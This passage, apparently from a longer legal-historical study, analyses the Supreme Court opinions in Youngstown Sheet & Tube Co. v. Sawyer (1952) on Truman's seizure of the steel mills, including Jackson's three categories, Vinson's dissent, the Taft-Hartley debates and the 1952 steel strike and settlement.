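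Black concluded that the seizure was lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. The President's part in making laws is limited to recommending and vetoing them. Black wrote that Executive Order 10340 resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, set the policy down as a rule, and authorized an official to make further rules to carry it out. The order carried out Truman's own policy, not one that Congress had adopted. The Take Care Clause therefore counted against the government, because a duty to execute the laws implies that someone else makes them.

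Black's objection that the order set a policy Congress had not adopted works well against the third clause, which let Sawyer set wages for most of an industry. It is less convincing as a general rule. Washington's neutrality proclamation, which Perlman had cited, also announced a policy that Congress had not adopted, and Black gave no test for telling a proper presidential policy from an improper one. Frankfurter joined the opinion but wrote that the separation of powers seemed to him "more complicated and flexible" than Black made it sound.

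Douglas reached Black's conclusion by relying on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it condemns. He reasoned that taking over a plant, even for a week, is a condemnation. Because only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, he concluded that only Congress can authorize one, or make lawful one that the President has already carried out. He put seizures by armies during military operations in a separate category. Perlman had offered the duty to pay compensation as proof that the President's power had limits, but Douglas used it as a reason to deny that the President had the power. The government could have replied that Congress had already agreed, in the Tucker Act, to let owners sue for property the government takes. But that reply conflicts with older cases, one of which Douglas cited, that denied payment when the official had no authority.

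None of this fully answered Perlman's argument that Truman was executing a long list of treaties and defense laws by keeping the mills open. Frankfurter relied on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in his *Myers* dissent that the duty to execute the laws does not go beyond the laws or require a president to achieve more than Congress has left within his power. Jackson read the Take Care Clause together with the Fifth Amendment's rule that no one shall lose property without due process of law. The first gives officials authority "that reaches so far as there is law," and the second gives private people a right that this authority go no further. Jackson's answer is better, because a president executes an appropriation for tanks by buying tanks, and the appropriation does not require a steel mill's owner to hand over the mill.

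### The commander in chief

Black rejected the military argument in one paragraph. He wrote that the government's cases concerned commanders in day-to-day fighting. He held that even a broad reading of "theater of war" did not give the President power to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production, because that was a job for lawmakers.

One part of the argument alarmed Jackson. Perlman had reasoned that because Truman sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could also secure the steel they needed. Jackson could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than that a president could enlarge his power at home by sending forces abroad, where Congress and the courts control him least. He contrasted this with Jefferson's conduct in 1801, when Jefferson sent warships to the Mediterranean without asking Congress. One of them captured a Tripolitan cruiser, but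 the Americans disabled the ship and let it go because Jefferson thought he needed Congress's approval for anything beyond defense.

The text of the Constitution also supported Jackson. It gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to provide a navy, so supplying them is primarily Congress's responsibility. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets the army quarter soldiers in a private house only in a manner prescribed by law. If a commander in chief needs a statute to do that, it is hard to believe that he can take over the steel industry without one. The amendment protects houses, not factories, but it still defeats the general claim that military need is enough. Jackson would have given the President great latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to use it at home in a lawful dispute between industry and labor.

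Burton wrote that the case did not resemble an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and that he was not deciding what a president could do in either situation. He added that no one claimed the seizure was a military command to a nation mobilized for total war.

### Adding the clauses together

The Supreme Court's official summary of the decision lists the rejection of the aggregate argument as a separate holding, but the opinions give little reasoning for it. Black stated the government's claim that the power could be implied from the aggregate of the President's powers, then rejected each clause in turn and went no further. Jackson did the same at greater length. Neither explicitly explained why grants of power that are insufficient individually cannot be sufficient together.

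Jackson's reading of the clauses answers the argument that together they authorized the seizure. In his view, the opening clause of Article II added no power to those listed after it, the Take Care Clause gave the President authority only as far as the law reached, and the Commander in Chief Clause left military supply to Congress. Combining the clauses might have mattered if each had given the President part of a power to take property, but Jackson found no part of that power in any of them.

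Justice Jackson treated the government's appeal to "inherent" power as a fourth claim, separate from the three constitutional clauses. He complained that lawyers used "inherent," "implied," "plenary," "war" and "emergency" powers almost interchangeably, with no fixed meaning. Baldridge had done so when he argued before Judge Pine.

### Whether an emergency creates power

Douglas accepted that the emergency was serious, but he wrote that it "did not create power" and only marked an occasion for using power that already existed. Frankfurter argued that even if the President lacked authority to meet a crisis, the government was not helpless, because Congress could act.

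Douglas also warned that although Truman, whom he called kindly, had used the seizure power to bring about a wage increase, a later president might use it to prevent one or to curb unions. That possibility gave the steelworkers, who were supporting the government in the lawsuit, reason for concern.

Jackson gave the fullest argument. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies, but the only extraordinary crisis power they expressly provided for was suspending habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had also understood that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He noted that Germany's Weimar constitution let its president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement, and that governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all those rights. France and Britain had also used emergency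 powers, but their parliaments granted them and could end them. Jackson inferred that such powers are compatible with free government only when they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

Jackson conceded that the foreign examples might prove little about whether emergency powers were wise, and he did not think a ruling for Truman would lead straight to dictatorship. He had more useful evidence from American law. In 1939 the Attorney General had listed 99 statutes that gave the executive extra powers in war or emergency, so Congress could grant such powers in advance, with limits that citizens could look up. Jackson wrote that a power without a statute "either has no beginning or it has no end."

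This was in effect the Court's answer to Baldridge, whose claims Adler compares with those made for Charles I in the *Ship Money* case of 1637. Charles had claimed that he alone could judge whether the kingdom was in danger and how to meet that danger. Jackson referred to the same dispute over royal power in his last footnote, in which Chief Justice Coke tells an angry James I that the king is under God and the law.

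Clark did not join in any of this, and Frankfurter and Burton went only part of the way.

### Past seizures

Black considered earlier seizures irrelevant. Even if other presidents had taken businesses without authority from Congress, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws.

Frankfurter took history more seriously, so his treatment of it is more damaging to the government. He accepted that long practice can help define "executive Power" if presidents have followed it consistently, Congress has known about it, and nobody has challenged it. The practice in *Midwest Oil*, where presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years, met that standard.

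Frankfurter then reviewed the government's past seizures. Lincoln had taken railroads where fighting had already cut off troops on their way to the capital, and Congress ratified his order. Woodrow Wilson made eleven industrial seizures, all under actual or claimed statutory authority. Perlman had relied on Attorney General Biddle's testimony that the Smith & Wesson seizure was an exception, but Frankfurter cited a 1919 War Department letter as evidence that the officers who took the factory believed they were acting under a statute.

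The remaining precedents were Franklin Roosevelt's twelve seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act. Frankfurter set aside three because they had statutory support. He set aside another six because they came after Congress declared war in December 1941, and Perlman had disclaimed any reliance on the powers that come with a declared war. Frankfurter did not say whether the other three, all made between June and December 1941, were lawful, but he concluded that three isolated cases did not amount to a practice.

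Even if the fighting in Korea made the six wartime seizures more relevant than Frankfurter allowed, including them would bring the total to only nine in two years, far short of the record in *Midwest Oil*.

Jackson pointed out that presidents had sometimes chosen not to rely on powers they thought they had. In 1917 Wilson told Congress that he no doubt already had authority to arm merchant ships, but still asked for its approval. When Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, he cited a 1917 statute and claimed no constitutional power. Jackson thought prudent presidents had avoided provoking a lawsuit over claims like Truman's.

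### Jackson's three categories

The justices discussed so far asked what the President could do alone. Jackson thought the answer usually depends on what Congress has done, because presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate." He sorted the possibilities into three groups, which he admitted were somewhat oversimplified.

1. The President acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. His authority is then at its greatest, since he has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. If a court strikes down his action, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
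2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. If Congress does nothing, he may in practice be able to act. Jackson expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against Congress's express or implied will. He then has only his own powers, minus whatever power Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not control the matter at all.

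Perlman had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first category. He could not undo this by citing the defense laws that Truman wanted to carry out. The concession also meant he could not rely on many of his precedents because, as Jackson noted, the broadest judicial statements about presidential power came from cases in which Congress had authorized the president's actions.

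Jackson then ruled out the second category because Congress had not left the seizure of private property "an open field." It had set policies in three laws, the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act, and Truman's seizure was inconsistent with all three.

The seizure therefore belonged in the third category, where the government had to show that Congress could not forbid a president to take over a strikebound industry. Perlman had never been willing to argue this. Under questioning, he first refused to concede that Congress could overrule the President, but later said that its power was not in question, which left the government without the argument it needed to win.

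Almost everything in Jackson's scheme depends on how a presidential action is classified, and his rule for classifying it is loose. He inferred from the routes Congress had provided that it did not want the President to make up another, though he did not claim that any of the three laws forbade the seizure. Frankfurter had better evidence of what Congress wanted.

### What Congress did in 1947

Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act soon after the wartime power to seize plants had run out, and after a winter of telephone and coal strikes. According to Frankfurter, its members thoroughly considered a new seizure power. A House amendment would have let the President seize any industry in which a threatened stoppage endangered public health or security, but it lost by more than three to one. Senator Taft explained that his committee had preferred to wait for an actual emergency and then pass a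 law to fit it. He thought 80 days would give Congress plenty of time.

Truman could argue that Congress had declined to grant the power without prohibiting its use, and that he had never needed the amendment because his power came from the Constitution. Frankfurter replied that Congress had expressed its will as clearly as if it had written a prohibition into the act. He pointed out that the Court had recently treated the sponsors' explanations of the act as part of its meaning, and he thought that spelling out the prohibition would have been almost offensively clumsy drafting.

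The vote alone would be weak evidence, since a rejected amendment is not a law. Frankfurter's reading is persuasive because it also fits the law that Congress passed. When an 80-day injunction ends without a settlement, the act requires the President to report to Congress with his recommendations, which leaves the next step to Congress. Truman complained in his 1947 veto message, which Frankfurter quoted in a footnote, that the bill made it "mandatory for the President to transfer the whole problem to the Congress." Congress then overrode the veto.

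Frankfurter also rejected Perlman's argument based on the Defense Production Act. The act had created a second way to handle labor disputes, but it provided only for mediation, since the Wage Stabilization Board could only recommend terms. When Congress decided to let the Board continue hearing disputes, nobody asked Congress to approve seizure as the next step. Frankfurter wrote that finding approval for seizure in that decision was "to make something out of nothing." He used the same history against the government's case on the injunction, reasoning that judges should not reweigh the public interest when Congress had already weighed it.

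Burton relied almost entirely on this ground. He thought the Taft-Hartley Act described the steel emergency so accurately that it clearly applied. Truman had lawfully chosen the Board instead, but neither procedure gave him the power to seize the mills, even after he had exhausted one or both. Black also cited the 1947 vote, though his theory did not depend on it. Under that theory, only Congress could authorize a seizure, so Truman would have lost even if Congress had been silent.

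### Clark's narrower ground

Clark agreed with the government on more points than any other justice in the majority. He wrote that the Constitution gives the President "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency," and that the Constitution's survival might depend on it. He did not care whether people called this power residual, inherent, implied or something else. He also wrote that the President's lawyers had used such words with the utmost sincerity. Clark was a former Attorney General, and he seems to have been answering Jackson, another former Attorney General, who had remarked that attorneys general claim everything.

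Clark then added the condition that the President must follow any specific procedures Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand. Where there are none, his power to act depends on how grave the situation is. Clark took this rule from *Little v. Barreme*, the ship-seizure case that Davis had read to the justices. The decision firmly supports the first half, but its only support for the second is Marshall's cautious remark that the President might have had the power if Congress had said nothing.

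Clark voted against the government mainly because of Section 18. He was prepared to assume that the union's 99-day delay had given the government everything an 80-day injunction could, though he thought this an exaggeration. But Section 18 expressly allowed seizure, and the government had neither tried to use it nor explained why. Earlier versions of the law had covered only producers that "refused" defense orders. The 1948 version also covered producers that failed to fill them, which made it easier to apply to a company whose workers had walked out. An order did not have to take up the plant's whole capacity, and the procedure could be quick. In September 1918 the War Department served a compulsory order on an enameling company in Pennsylvania and seized it the same day.

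Clark's vote is more consistent with his 1949 letter on inherent power than it seems. The letter concerned what a president could do if Congress repealed the Taft-Hartley emergency procedures, which were still in force in 1952. Jackson discussed the letter in a footnote, without naming Clark, and remarked that its citations all involved powers that Congress had authorized.

### Counting the votes

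Formally, five justices joined an opinion holding that only Congress could authorize this seizure, which supports Adler's description of the decision as a repudiation of inherent emergency power. The encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* calls the decision "far from a repudiation" because so many justices wrote separately or dissented.

The justices' individual opinions fit the encyclopedia article's account better. Only Black and Douglas denied that a president could ever make this kind of seizure without Congress. *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, a journal article, also sets these two apart from the others. Frankfurter, Burton and Clark ruled against Truman because Congress had ruled out this kind of seizure. Frankfurter expressly declined to say how he would have ruled if there had been no legislation, or if the seizure had been short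 and bound to end automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's order set no end date and left Sawyer to decide when to return the mills.

Jackson falls between the two groups. He decided the case in his third category, which depends on what Congress had done, and he left room in the second for a president to act when Congress is silent. But his attack on emergency power applies whether or not Congress has acted. He also wrote that taking property because the armed forces need it is not a military prerogative "without support of law." The fairest count is two justices against any such power, three who held only that Congress had ruled it out, and Jackson leaning strongly toward the first two.

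The position all six justices shared was narrower than any of their individual opinions. Milestone Documents summarizes the common ground of the concurring opinions as the view that the President cannot seize private property when Congress has prohibited it by statute. Even this is slightly too strong, because no statute contained the prohibition and the justices had to infer it.

*Youngstown* did not settle whether a president may seize a business when Congress has been silent. A lawyer opposing such a seizure would quote Black's opinion for the Court. A lawyer defending it would point out that four justices, Clark and the three dissenters, accepted some emergency power without a statute, and that Frankfurter and Burton left the question open. Burton specifically distinguished an emergency in which Congress "outlines no governmental policy," although the dangers he had in mind were invasion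 and attack, which are far more serious than a strike. In later cases the Supreme Court has generally used Jackson's categories, under which silence helps a president but does not guarantee that he wins.

A defender of the argument would have a harder time showing that Congress had been silent. In 1952 the justices inferred its will from a rejected amendment, an injunction procedure, and seizure laws whose conditions Truman had not met. By Frankfurter's count, Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits. With so many laws, a court that looks for Congress's will on seizing private businesses in general will nearly always find some evidence of it. Clark's narrower test is whether Congress provided for "the type of crisis" the President faced, so the outcome could depend on how broadly a judge describes the crisis.

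## Chief Justice Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, would have let Sawyer keep the mills. If Vinson did assure Truman in advance that the seizure was legal, he had a personal reason to defend it, but that has no bearing on whether he was right. His opinion fills more than forty pages of the Supreme Court's report and defends the seizure better than Baldridge or Perlman did.

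Vinson began by dropping the claims that had hurt the government most. He assumed that a court could restrain Sawyer and that the companies deserved an injunction if the seizure was unconstitutional. He therefore did not rely on Baldridge's argument that Sawyer shared the President's immunity, or on Perlman's argument that the country's need for steel was reason enough to refuse an injunction. He also assumed, without deciding, that judges could review a president's finding of an emergency. The remaining question was whether a president may take property without a statute authorizing it, to keep Congress's programs going until Congress can decide what to do.

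### From the emergency to the Take Care Clause

Vinson could easily show that there was an emergency. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and the steel companies had not contested the government's affidavits about steel. Their lawyer had told the Court that the mills would run again "sooner or later." Vinson replied that this would be little comfort to soldiers whose lives depended on ammunition, and he saw no evidence that a strike would be short.

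He then noted that Congress had raised the Defense Department's budget from an average of less than $13 billion a year before the war to $60 billion for 1952, mostly to buy equipment made of steel. It had also enacted price and wage controls, and in 1951 a Senate committee had used steel as its example of the danger of inflation. As Vinson saw it, the two programs conflicted on the night of 8 April. Truman could keep the mills running by granting the companies' price demand, which would disrupt price controls, or he could refuse and let a strike halt weapons production. Vinson wrote that rather than fail to carry out either program, the President "acted to execute both."

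Perlman had also listed defense laws under the Take Care Clause, but he had mixed that argument with a claim to all of the government's executive power. Vinson praised a strong presidency and quoted Hamilton on the need for energy in the executive, but he rested his conclusion on the duty to execute the laws. His theory was narrower because a power to carry out Congress's programs would end if Congress repealed them. A power that comes from the office itself is harder to limit because it has no particular purpose. Vinson could therefore accept, as Douglas did, that an emergency does not create power. In his view, the emergency was the occasion for using a power that already existed.

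Vinson's best authority on the Take Care Clause was a speech that John Marshall gave in the House of Representatives in 1800, before he became Chief Justice. President John Adams had issued a warrant for the arrest of Jonathan Robbins to carry out a treaty's extradition terms, and his critics objected that no statute said how to do it. Marshall answered that the treaty was a law and the President had a duty to execute it. Until Congress prescribed a method, the President could use "any means" the executive had. Vinson also cited *In re Neagle* and *In re Debs*, in which the Court had let presidents protect a justice and the mails without specific legislation.

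Vinson compared the seizure to a judicial stay, which keeps a situation as it is so that a court still has something to decide. Truman had likewise kept the situation as it was for Congress, reporting to it the next morning and promising to accept its decision. Under what Vinson called the "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, a president could only send Congress a message, and could not even save its programs so that it would "have something left to act upon." He thought Truman's promise disposed of the charge that Truman was claiming unlimited power, and complained that much of the argument in the case had been aimed at "straw men."

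Vinson also reviewed how presidents since Washington had acted on their own initiative, including in most of the seizures on Perlman's list. He added that the lack of any Supreme Court test of emergency plant seizures was no sign that they were illegal. It is not evidence of their legality either, and Jackson had noticed that presidents tended to avoid provoking such a test.

### What Midwest Oil adds

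Most of the precedents on Vinson's list involved presidents who acted when Congress had said nothing. *Midwest Oil* was more useful to him because President Taft had acted against a statute. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, write that Congress opened all federal oil land to exploration and purchase by citizens in 1897, which set off a land rush in California and elsewhere. By 1909 the director of the Geological Survey warned that the government would soon have no oil land left in California. Taft withdrew the land that September "in aid of proposed legislation," and the Supreme Court upheld him.

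Vinson argued that if a president may go against an express statute to preserve something for Congress, he may surely act for the same purpose when no statute forbids it. Truman's reason was also more urgent, since Taft was conserving oil and Truman was supplying an army at war.

John W. Davis, who argued the steel companies' case in 1952, had represented the government in *Midwest Oil* as Solicitor General. Vinson quoted Davis's old brief for several pages. In it, Davis said that some subjects belong to Congress, some to the President and some to both, and that in the shared area the President may act until Congress does. He called the oil rush "an emergency" with "no time to wait for the action of Congress." He also argued that the President's constitutional duties should be "taken collectively," which is very close to Perlman's theory of aggregate powers.

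Lawyers argue for whoever hires them, so the reversal proves little about Davis. The old brief also helps Vinson less than he seems to have thought. In the passages Vinson quoted, Davis denied that the President had any authority "to disregard the wishes of Congress" on a subject within its control once it had expressed them. Davis also said nobody could claim that Congress had ever specifically considered the possibility of situations like those in his precedents. But in 1947 Congress had considered strikes like this one and voted on seizure.

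*United States v. Midwest Oil Company* (1915) is also narrower than Vinson's use of it. According to the official summary, presidents had been withdrawing public land without special permission since early in the country's history, and nobody had ever repudiated the power. The Supreme Court held, roughly, that Congress had known about this practice for decades and put up with it, not that a president may contradict a statute whenever he is saving something for Congress. It left open whether a president could have withdrawn land without permission before the practice existed. Frankfurter had found no comparable practice of seizing private plants.

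The land also belonged to the public, and a citizen who had not yet begun to acquire a right to it had nothing to lose. This weakens Vinson's comparison even if one accepts the idea of interim action.

The oil withdrawal does show how interim action ought to end. In June 1910, nine months after Taft withdrew the land, Congress passed a law on such withdrawals. The law took no side on the oil claims already in dispute, and the courts settled them.

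### Vinson's answer on Taft-Hartley

Vinson pointed out that the companies admitted Taft-Hartley's emergency procedures were optional and did not claim that the act prohibited seizure. He then took up Perlman's argument that the Defense Production Act had given Truman a second lawful route, through the Wage Stabilization Board, and added detail about the House's decision in 1951 to keep the Board's role in disputes. Representative Lucas, who wanted to end that role, warned his colleagues that the Board resembled the War Labor Board of the Second World War, and that the government had seized plants when companies or unions defied the earlier board. The House rejected his amendment by 217 votes to 113.

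Vinson also pointed out that the Board could check the proposed raise against the wage controls, which a Taft-Hartley board of inquiry could not have done. He concluded that Truman had exhausted the available procedures by 8 April.

Vinson thought the two seizure statutes supported his position. Section 18 let a president seize a plant for failing to fill one order, and he found it hard to believe that a Congress willing to allow this would forbid a seizure on which the whole defense program depended.

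Vinson's opinion has a large gap here because he never mentions the House's 1947 vote against a seizure power, although Minton, who joined the dissent, had raised Congress's choice at oral argument. Vinson treated other rejected amendments as evidence of what Congress thought. He cited the defeat of the Lucas amendment as a sign that Congress accepted the Board, and the defeat of a 1943 amendment as a sign that it thought Roosevelt's coal seizure was already lawful. The 1947 proposal also lost by a larger margin than the Lucas amendment.

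A defender of the dissent could say that the 1947 vote concerned peacetime and that Korea had changed the situation. Frankfurter answered that after the war began, Truman asked Congress for specific new powers and received most of them, but never said he needed the seizure power it had rejected in 1947. Vinson's own account supports that answer, since he noted that after the attack in Korea, Truman asked for authority to requisition property and Congress granted it.

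The 1951 debate is also weaker evidence than Vinson made it out to be. A Senate committee that studied the Board that year mentioned seizure, but it attributed the President's power to the Selective Service Act and said the power existed independently of the Board. A member of Congress who read the report would have expected a president to seize a plant under that act, subject to its conditions. Congress's refusal to abolish the Board's role therefore does not show that it expected a seizure outside the statutes.

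Vinson's inference from Section 18 has a similar weakness. Congress had attached conditions to the seizure power, including that the government first place an order. Those conditions would mean very little if a president could ignore them whenever the stakes were high, since that is when he is most likely to want to seize something. Vinson also did not explain Truman's failure to use Section 18, which mattered most to Clark.

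Marshall's speech of 1800 raises the same difficulty. Marshall said that the President could choose the means of executing a treaty until Congress chose for him, but also that Congress "unquestionably, may prescribe the mode," a sentence Vinson quoted. Vinson's argument therefore depends on showing that Congress had prescribed nothing for a steel strike during a defense emergency. But Congress had prescribed at least an injunction, a report and a decision of its own.

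### Congress's silence after the seizure

Vinson stressed that Congress had still not rejected the seizure when the Court ruled, and took this as further proof that Truman had not defied Congress. His argument has some merit, because members were introducing bills on the subject throughout those weeks, and a clear majority that thought the seizure an outrage could have said so quickly.

But Congress's silence favors whoever already holds the property. A president who needs a law first has to persuade both houses to pass one. Under Vinson's theory, the government keeps the mills until both houses agree to return them, so either house can prevent their return by doing nothing. Opponents of the seizure may also have been waiting for the lawsuit, as Burton and Jackson had suggested at oral argument.

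Vinson repeatedly wrote that Truman had acted only "until Congress could act," but this theory of interim action weakens the case for continuing the seizure. Congress was in session on 9 April, so it could act from the first morning. Frankfurter quoted Senator Irving Ives, who had told the Senate in 1950 that Congress did not expect to adjourn during the emergency and would be "readily available" to legislate if a serious stoppage threatened. By the time the Court ruled, Sawyer had held the mills for 55 days. If the seizure was meant to give Congress a chance to decide, it had done so well before June, and continuing it needed some other justification.

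Truman also weakened this argument in his message of 9 April by saying he saw no need for immediate action by Congress, since a president who meant only to hold things until Congress decided would have asked it to decide. Frankfurter thought this message and the letter of 21 April "clearly" fell short of Taft-Hartley, which required the President to report on the failed attempts to settle the dispute and request any further power he wanted.

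### Whether "temporary" is a limit

Vinson wrote that the government's possession was unquestionably temporary. Nobody doubted that Truman wanted to return the mills, but a court could not enforce that intention, and the order let Sawyer decide how long to hold them. Past seizure laws had set clearer limits, including one that required the government to return a plant within 60 days after it was producing efficiently again.

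The comparison with a judicial stay fails for a similar reason. A court that grants a stay is supposed to be neutral between the parties and to keep things as they are. Truman had already taken a side on wages, and only the Court's order of 3 May kept Sawyer from changing them. So when Vinson wrote in June that the seizure had been effective "not in settling the dispute" but in saving the defense programs, he was describing a milder seizure than the one Truman had ordered.

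The scope of Vinson's theory is also a problem. He said the Court did not need to consider the seizure of "a farm, a corner grocery store or even a single industrial plant," because this strike would have shut down the country's entire basic steel production. Yet one of his main precedents, the North American Aviation seizure, involved one plant, and he emphasized how small that dispute was to show that the steel case was stronger. He also relied on Attorney General Biddle's opinion on seizing the retailer Montgomery Ward. If those seizures were lawful, his rule extends to a single plant, and possibly to a store.

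### Whether the President created the gap

Vinson called the seizure "the only course open to" Truman that was consistent with his duty. He added that it made no difference whether the stoppage came from a dispute between the union and the companies or from one that either had with the government over wage or price controls.

The conflict between the weapons program and price controls arose partly from how Truman's own officials used the discretion Congress had given them. The price office, not Congress, had decided how large an increase in steel prices to allow, and the companies wanted about four times as much. Truman had good reasons to refuse, and a president should not have to pay whatever an industry demands in wartime. But he was choosing between a large price increase and a strike, and it is a stretch to say that the statutes themselves had trapped him.

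Frankfurter observed that Congress in 1947 had apparently assumed that shutdowns in basic industries would come with enough warning for it to legislate. Truman had known about the danger since December, and he had the Board's recommendations 19 days before the seizure. He had a respectable reason to wait, because the talks went on until the evening of 8 April and a request for a seizure law might have led one side to stop bargaining. But that reason no longer applied once the talks ended, and he still did not ask for a law the next day.

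The dissent contains no rule about a president who runs out of time through his own choices. Vinson's test depends only on the situation on the last night, when seizure is the only option left, so a president who wanted the power could get it by waiting. A judge could prevent this by asking when the president first saw the danger and what he had asked Congress to do about it, and Truman would have done badly on that test.

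### When the reasoning would support a seizure

On Vinson's reasoning, a president could seize a business without a statute if he met these conditions:

1. Sworn evidence shows an immediate danger to the nation.
2. A stoppage would wreck programs that Congress has enacted and paid for.
3. No statute forbids the seizure, and the president has already used the procedures that Congress provided for such a dispute.
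4. He takes the property only for a time, to keep things as they are.
5. He tells Congress at once and agrees to do what it decides.

Almost any president could meet the second condition, because Congress pays for programs in nearly every part of national life and most of them depend on private suppliers. The fifth is also easy to meet, since a president can write a message to Congress quickly and can later break a promise to obey it. Still, a president who refused to make that promise could not rely on Vinson's dissent, which treated it as the answer to the charge of unlimited power.

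The first condition would be harder to meet than it was in 1952. A national steel strike would obviously have hurt the war effort, so the companies did not dispute the evidence. Owners accused of endangering the country in a less obvious way would bring their own experts. A judge might then have to decide whether courts can review the president's finding, a question on which Vinson only assumed an answer.

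Any president can control the fourth by writing the limits into the order. He could set an end date, freeze wages and other terms, and have the property returned automatically unless Congress votes to continue the seizure. Frankfurter had declined to rule on that kind of seizure. Truman could have signed such an order on 8 April, though he could not then have threatened to raise wages.

That leaves the third condition, which a president can do the least about because it depends on what earlier Congresses have done. The dissent fits best where a danger arrives without warning, no law deals with anything like it, and Congress cannot meet in time. Vinson's criticism of Black is strongest there, because if only Congress can ever authorize a seizure, the President must wait however grave the danger, even when nobody else can act. Burton saw this problem and left open what a president could do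 about an invasion or threatened attack. The steel case was a poor test of the question, because a federal board had been handling the labor dispute since December and Congress was in session.

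## The strike after the ruling, and whether better arguments would have won

Truman gave the mills back on 2 June, as soon as the Court ruled, and the steelworkers walked out the same day. The Labor Department's official account, *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953), puts the number of workers in the steel stoppage at about 560,000 and lists some 30,000 iron-ore miners who also struck. The strike lasted 53 days and accounted for about two-fifths of the working time the country lost to strikes that year.

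White House talks from 5 to 9 June produced no agreement, although both sides promised to help make the steel that the troops in Korea needed. Truman addressed Congress on 10 June.

### Truman's request for a seizure law

In his speech (Truman Library, 1952), Truman asked Congress for authority to run the mills until the two sides settled. Special boards would determine fair compensation for the owners and fair wages for the workers, so wages could rise during the seizure. He also described an alternative he disliked, a law directing him to seek a Taft-Hartley injunction without waiting for a board of inquiry. He said Congress could choose either course but he could use only Taft-Hartley, although his lawyers had spent two months arguing that he was not limited to it.

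The Senate rejected Truman's proposal by 47 votes to 32, voted down two other seizure plans, and then asked him by 49 votes to 30 to use the Taft-Hartley Act. Congress repeated that request in amendments to the Defense Production Act that took effect on 1 July. The seizure had begun as a way to enforce the Wage Stabilization Board's recommendations, but it helped bring about the Board's end. The same amendments replaced it with a new board that had no power to recommend settlements.

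Truman did not take the advice to use the Taft-Hartley Act in the steel strike, but six months later he used it against the same union. About 1,600 workers had been on strike since August at an American Locomotive plant in Dunkirk, New York, that supplied pipe for atomic energy plants. Truman appointed a board of inquiry on 3 December, the board reported on the 11th, and on the 12th a judge ordered the strikers back to work. Most returned within days. The union argued that the act's emergency provisions were unconstitutional and lost. The judge also accepted that conditions in Korea were "tantamount to war," which Perlman had struggled to establish in May. This was easier for a judge to accept when a statute already gave him the power to act.

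The procedure took nine days in the Dunkirk case, about as long as Truman had told Congress it would. The case counts against his warning that an injunction might not restart production, though one plant is a much easier test than a whole industry.

### Fifty-three days without steel

In the strike's seventh week, TIME's *The Administration* put the loss at 16 million tons, or 15 percent of a year's production. At that rate, seven weeks of normal output would have been a little over 14 million tons, so the figure probably includes the 2.5 million tons that TIME's *STEEL* had attributed to the short stoppages in the spring.

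The strike was a fair test of the predictions the government had sworn to in April. Lovett had called a prolonged stoppage "catastrophic," and Fowler had expected nearly all production of weapons that used steel to stop after eight weeks. The strike ended three days short of eight weeks. By then, according to Herlihy and colleagues, the Army's largest shell plant had closed, several makers of munitions and military trucks had announced that they would soon have to cut production, and Lovett was warning that the defense program was "grinding to a halt." Truman later insisted that soldiers had gone short of ammunition.

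Two scholars who wrote soon afterwards also thought the strike had hurt defense production, though neither gave figures. John Frank, a Yale law professor, wrote in *The United States Supreme Court* (1952), a review of the Court's year, that the shortage "began to bite into defense production". Glendon Schubert, a political scientist who thought the Court had decided the case wrongly, described "a serious cut in defense and munitions production" in *The Steel Case* (1953).

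Lovett himself supplied the best evidence on the other side. In a statement quoted in his U.S. Department of Defense biography, he said that the last six months of 1952 brought the biggest increases in American military effectiveness since rearmament began. The strike took up more than three weeks of that period. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the program had nearly stopped in July. Both can be true, since much of what the forces received that autumn may have been made from steel produced before June, and effectiveness also depends on training. But together they make it unlikely that the strike was a catastrophe for rearmament.

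Part of the explanation is that manufacturers had plenty of steel when the strike began. In May, TIME reported that a mill executive in Cleveland thought inventories were the highest since the Second World War, that factories in the Connecticut Valley had enough for up to six months, and that dealers were selling below the legal maximum price. These stocks were mostly ordinary sheets and bars, so they are weaker evidence about supplies of the special alloys used in shells and engines. In July officials were trying to reopen selected mills just to make high-alloy steel for the most urgent military orders, which suggests that the shortage was worst for that kind of steel.

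The government also shifted much of the loss to civilians. After the settlement, it planned to raise the military's share of steel by half, to about a fifth of output, starting in the fourth quarter. TIME's *State of Business* expected that much of the lost civilian production would not be made up that year. Car dealers who normally kept a 30-day supply were down to as little as three days. The magazine still expected business to be good, partly because the strike had cleared out excess stocks.

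Lovett and Fowler were right that a long strike would hurt arms production, and by the seventh week it was doing so. The evidence for harm in the first days is much weaker. Truman had called the danger immediate in his seizure order, but on 10 June, a week after the mills closed, he told Congress that "we should be able to meet our most critical military needs." A danger that took weeks to develop would have justified asking Congress for a law, but it was a poor reason to act overnight without one.

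### What the settlement cost

On 24 July the union and six of the largest companies agreed on a two-year contract, and the men began returning two days later, once the ore miners had settled too. Annenberg Classroom's *A Decision to Limit Presidential Power* says that the contract came within one cent of the Board's recommendation. This must refer to wages alone, because the new benefits were worth a little more than 5 cents an hour, against at least 8 cents in the Board's plan. They were essentially the benefits the companies had offered in early April. The union also gave up the full union shop. New employees had to apply for membership but could withdraw between their 15th and 30th days.

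The companies got a price increase of $5.20 a ton on ordinary carbon steel, or $5.65 on average across all types. That was nearly double the $2.84 the price office had said it could allow, and less than half the $12 they had wanted in April.

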